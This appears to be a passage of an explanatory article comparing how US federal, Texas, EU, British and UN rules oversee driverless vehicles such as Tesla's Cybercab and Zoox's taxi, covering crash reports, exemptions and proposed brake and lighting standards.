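NHTSA checks cars after they reach the road, so it depends heavily on crash reports. UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months* (2026), relaying an Electrek report, describes what those crash reports contained by mid-November.

Cybercabs with nobody driving were involved in four crashes in Austin, all without injuries. In one, the car drove into a large pothole full of water at up to 5 miles an hour. In another, it drove over a raised concrete edge, a pavement and a kerb at up to 3 miles an hour. In the other two, a vehicle reversed into a stopped Cybercab and a pickup truck hit a Cybercab from behind.

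The other four crashes involved test cars with a driver behind a temporary steering wheel, supervising Tesla's driver assistance. One car was travelling at 53 miles an hour on a highway in Philadelphia when it collided with another car. Two of the crashes caused minor injuries. Tesla kept its descriptions of all four confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the software, the test driver or somebody else was at fault.

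These numbers are too small to show whether the Cybercab is safe, and without the miles driven they don't give a crash rate. The speeds are low partly because Tesla's driverless taxis mostly stay in limited areas and off highways. In 43 crash reports covering its whole robotaxi fleet, the median speed before the crash was 1 mile an hour. Low speeds keep injuries down, but they are weak evidence about how the cars would handle faster roads.

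Late checking also depends on manufacturers reporting crashes promptly. Condon noted that NHTSA is separately investigating why Tesla apparently failed to do so.

### The exemption route

A manufacturer that can't meet a standard may ask NHTSA for an exemption under Part 555. If NHTSA grants it, the manufacturer can make up to 2,500 vehicles a year that do not fully comply. Nuro, a start-up that built a small delivery vehicle with no room for people, obtained the first exemption for a driverless vehicle in 2020. General Motors applied in 2022 for the Origin, a Cruise shuttle without a steering wheel or pedals, but withdrew the application two years later.

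Amazon's driverless taxi company, Zoox, tried Tesla's approach first. In 2022 it certified that its own taxi, which also has no manual controls, met the standards. NHTSA investigated, and Axios describes a standoff of about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption. The agency closed its inquiry in August 2025.

Zoox applied that month for an exemption from parts of eight standards, including those for brakes, mirrors, lights and windscreen wipers. PolicyRisk's *Self-Driving Cars Get Special Pass from Safety Rules* (2026) summarises the notice NHTSA published the following March, which gave the public until 10 April to comment. The agency granted the exemption in July 2026, about 11 months after the application, and Zoox could start charging passengers.

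Unlike Tesla, Zoox accepted that its vehicle did not meet the standards. It applied for an exemption, arguing that the standards would prevent it from selling a vehicle at least as safe overall as one that met them. NHTSA therefore had to consider the safety of the whole vehicle before paid rides began, and it can attach conditions to an exemption. Under self-certification, Tesla could start charging passengers without first convincing NHTSA that its vehicle was safe overall.

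The cap of 2,500 would not have limited Tesla in 2026, though it is the obvious reason for the company to avoid this route, since Elon Musk wants to build Cybercabs by the millions. Tesla had registered 773 Cybercabs in Texas by 17 November, according to Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026). If Tesla had applied when production started in February and waited as long as Zoox did, it would have had an answer around January 2027, four months after its actual launch. It could have applied earlier, because it had shown the car publicly in October 2024.

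But an exemption would also have required Tesla to concede that the car did not comply, which would make it difficult to claim later that it could build a million of them without permission.

### What the new rules would change

NHTSA says it has begun work on eight rulemakings to adapt its standards to automated vehicles. In June 2026 it proposed removing the brake pedal requirement for vehicles that only an automated driving system can drive. These vehicles would still have to stop within the same distances, but NHTSA would test this without using a brake pedal.

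In October it proposed similar changes to the lighting standard. Cars built only for automated driving would no longer need manual controls for turn signals, hazard lights and headlamp beams. Manufacturers could also fit cyan marker lamps to show that software is driving, as long as the lamps met common requirements for colour, brightness and position. Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* quotes Maxim Vovenko, a member of the public, who warned that drivers might cut in front of a marked car because they expected it to give way. He may be right, but police and firefighters would benefit from knowing at a glance that there is no driver to signal to.

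It is unclear when the brake change will take effect. NHTSA has said it wants to finish its updates in the coming months, but Primary Ignition thought the brake rule was unlikely to be in use before 2028. Once final, the changes should mostly end the dispute over newly built Cybercabs and the need for an exemption capped at 2,500 vehicles.

That would remove a real obstacle, but the missing pedal is probably not very dangerous. The proposals on brakes and lights do not address whether the software will notice somebody in the road, which matters most to a pedestrian and is hard to establish.

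### Texas

States decide who may operate a driverless service, and for years Texas required very little of operators. Since 28 May 2026, under a law passed in 2025, companies have needed authorisation from the Texas Department of Motor Vehicles to run driverless vehicles commercially.

To get the authorisation, a company must state, among other things, that its cars can obey traffic laws, carry a recording device, comply with federal safety standards and can reach a minimal risk condition if the automated driving system fails. It must also give the state a plan for emergency workers. The department can restrict or suspend the authorisation if the cars endanger the public.

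This lets Texas act against a dangerous fleet but gives the state little evidence beforehand. California requires test miles and reviews a safety case before allowing paid driverless rides. In Texas, the company's statement that its cars meet federal standards is based on a certificate the company issued itself. If NHTSA decided that Tesla's certificate was wrong, the statement to Texas would be wrong too.

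### Approval before sale

In the European Union, a national authority has to approve a type of car before the manufacturer can sell it. For driverless cars, the authority reviews the manufacturer's safety evidence and safety management, and has the car tested. The authority would therefore have to accept the Cybercab's missing brake pedal before the car carried any passengers.

The tradeoff is slower growth, since the EU still caps most driverless cars at 1,500 registrations of each type a year. Soha's *Taxi tự lái Cybercab của Tesla đâm va 8 lần* (2026) contrasts this cap with Tesla's plan to make a million Cybercabs a year near Berlin from 2029. At that rate, the factory would produce enough cars to reach the EU's annual limit in about 13 hours.

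Britain has also chosen to require approval before use. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government authorises a vehicle only if it can drive itself safely and legally. The safety principles must aim for at least the standard of careful and competent human drivers, which is higher than that of the average driver. A company must take responsibility for how each authorised vehicle drives, and withholding safety information from the government can be a crime. The Act also provides for monitoring after authorisation and independent investigation of incidents. The government planned to have the full system running in the second half of 2027, so nobody yet knows how strictly officials will apply it.

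Manufacturers would prefer not to satisfy a different authority in every country. The United Nations forum on vehicle rules, whose regulations the EU and Britain use, has had a regulation on automated lane-keeping since 2020, but it covers little more than motorway driving. In January 2026 a UN working party agreed a draft regulation for automated driving systems in general. The draft combines a safety case and tests before approval with monitoring and reporting afterwards. The working party sent it to the full forum for a vote in June. Regulations adopted then normally take effect the following January, so it could not bind manufacturers in 2026.

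| System | What it can catch before paid rides | What it catches only afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US federal standards | Whatever the manufacturer finds and admits | Missing equipment and unsafe software |
| Texas authorisation | Missing insurance or emergency plans | False statements and dangerous driving |
| EU approval | Missing equipment and poor safety evidence | Rare situations and faults in later software |
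| British authorisation, once in force | Missing equipment, poor safety evidence and companies unfit to run the cars | Rare situations and faults in later software |

Approval before sale would be good at catching a case like the Cybercab's, where an inspector could see the disputed fact by opening the door. It would help less with a fault like the one behind Waymo's school bus recall, which a software update introduced to a fleet already carrying passengers. Under EU rules, a manufacturer must return to the approval authority when an update changes something the authority approved, but a reviewer would still have had to spot a side effect that Waymo's own engineers missed before the release.
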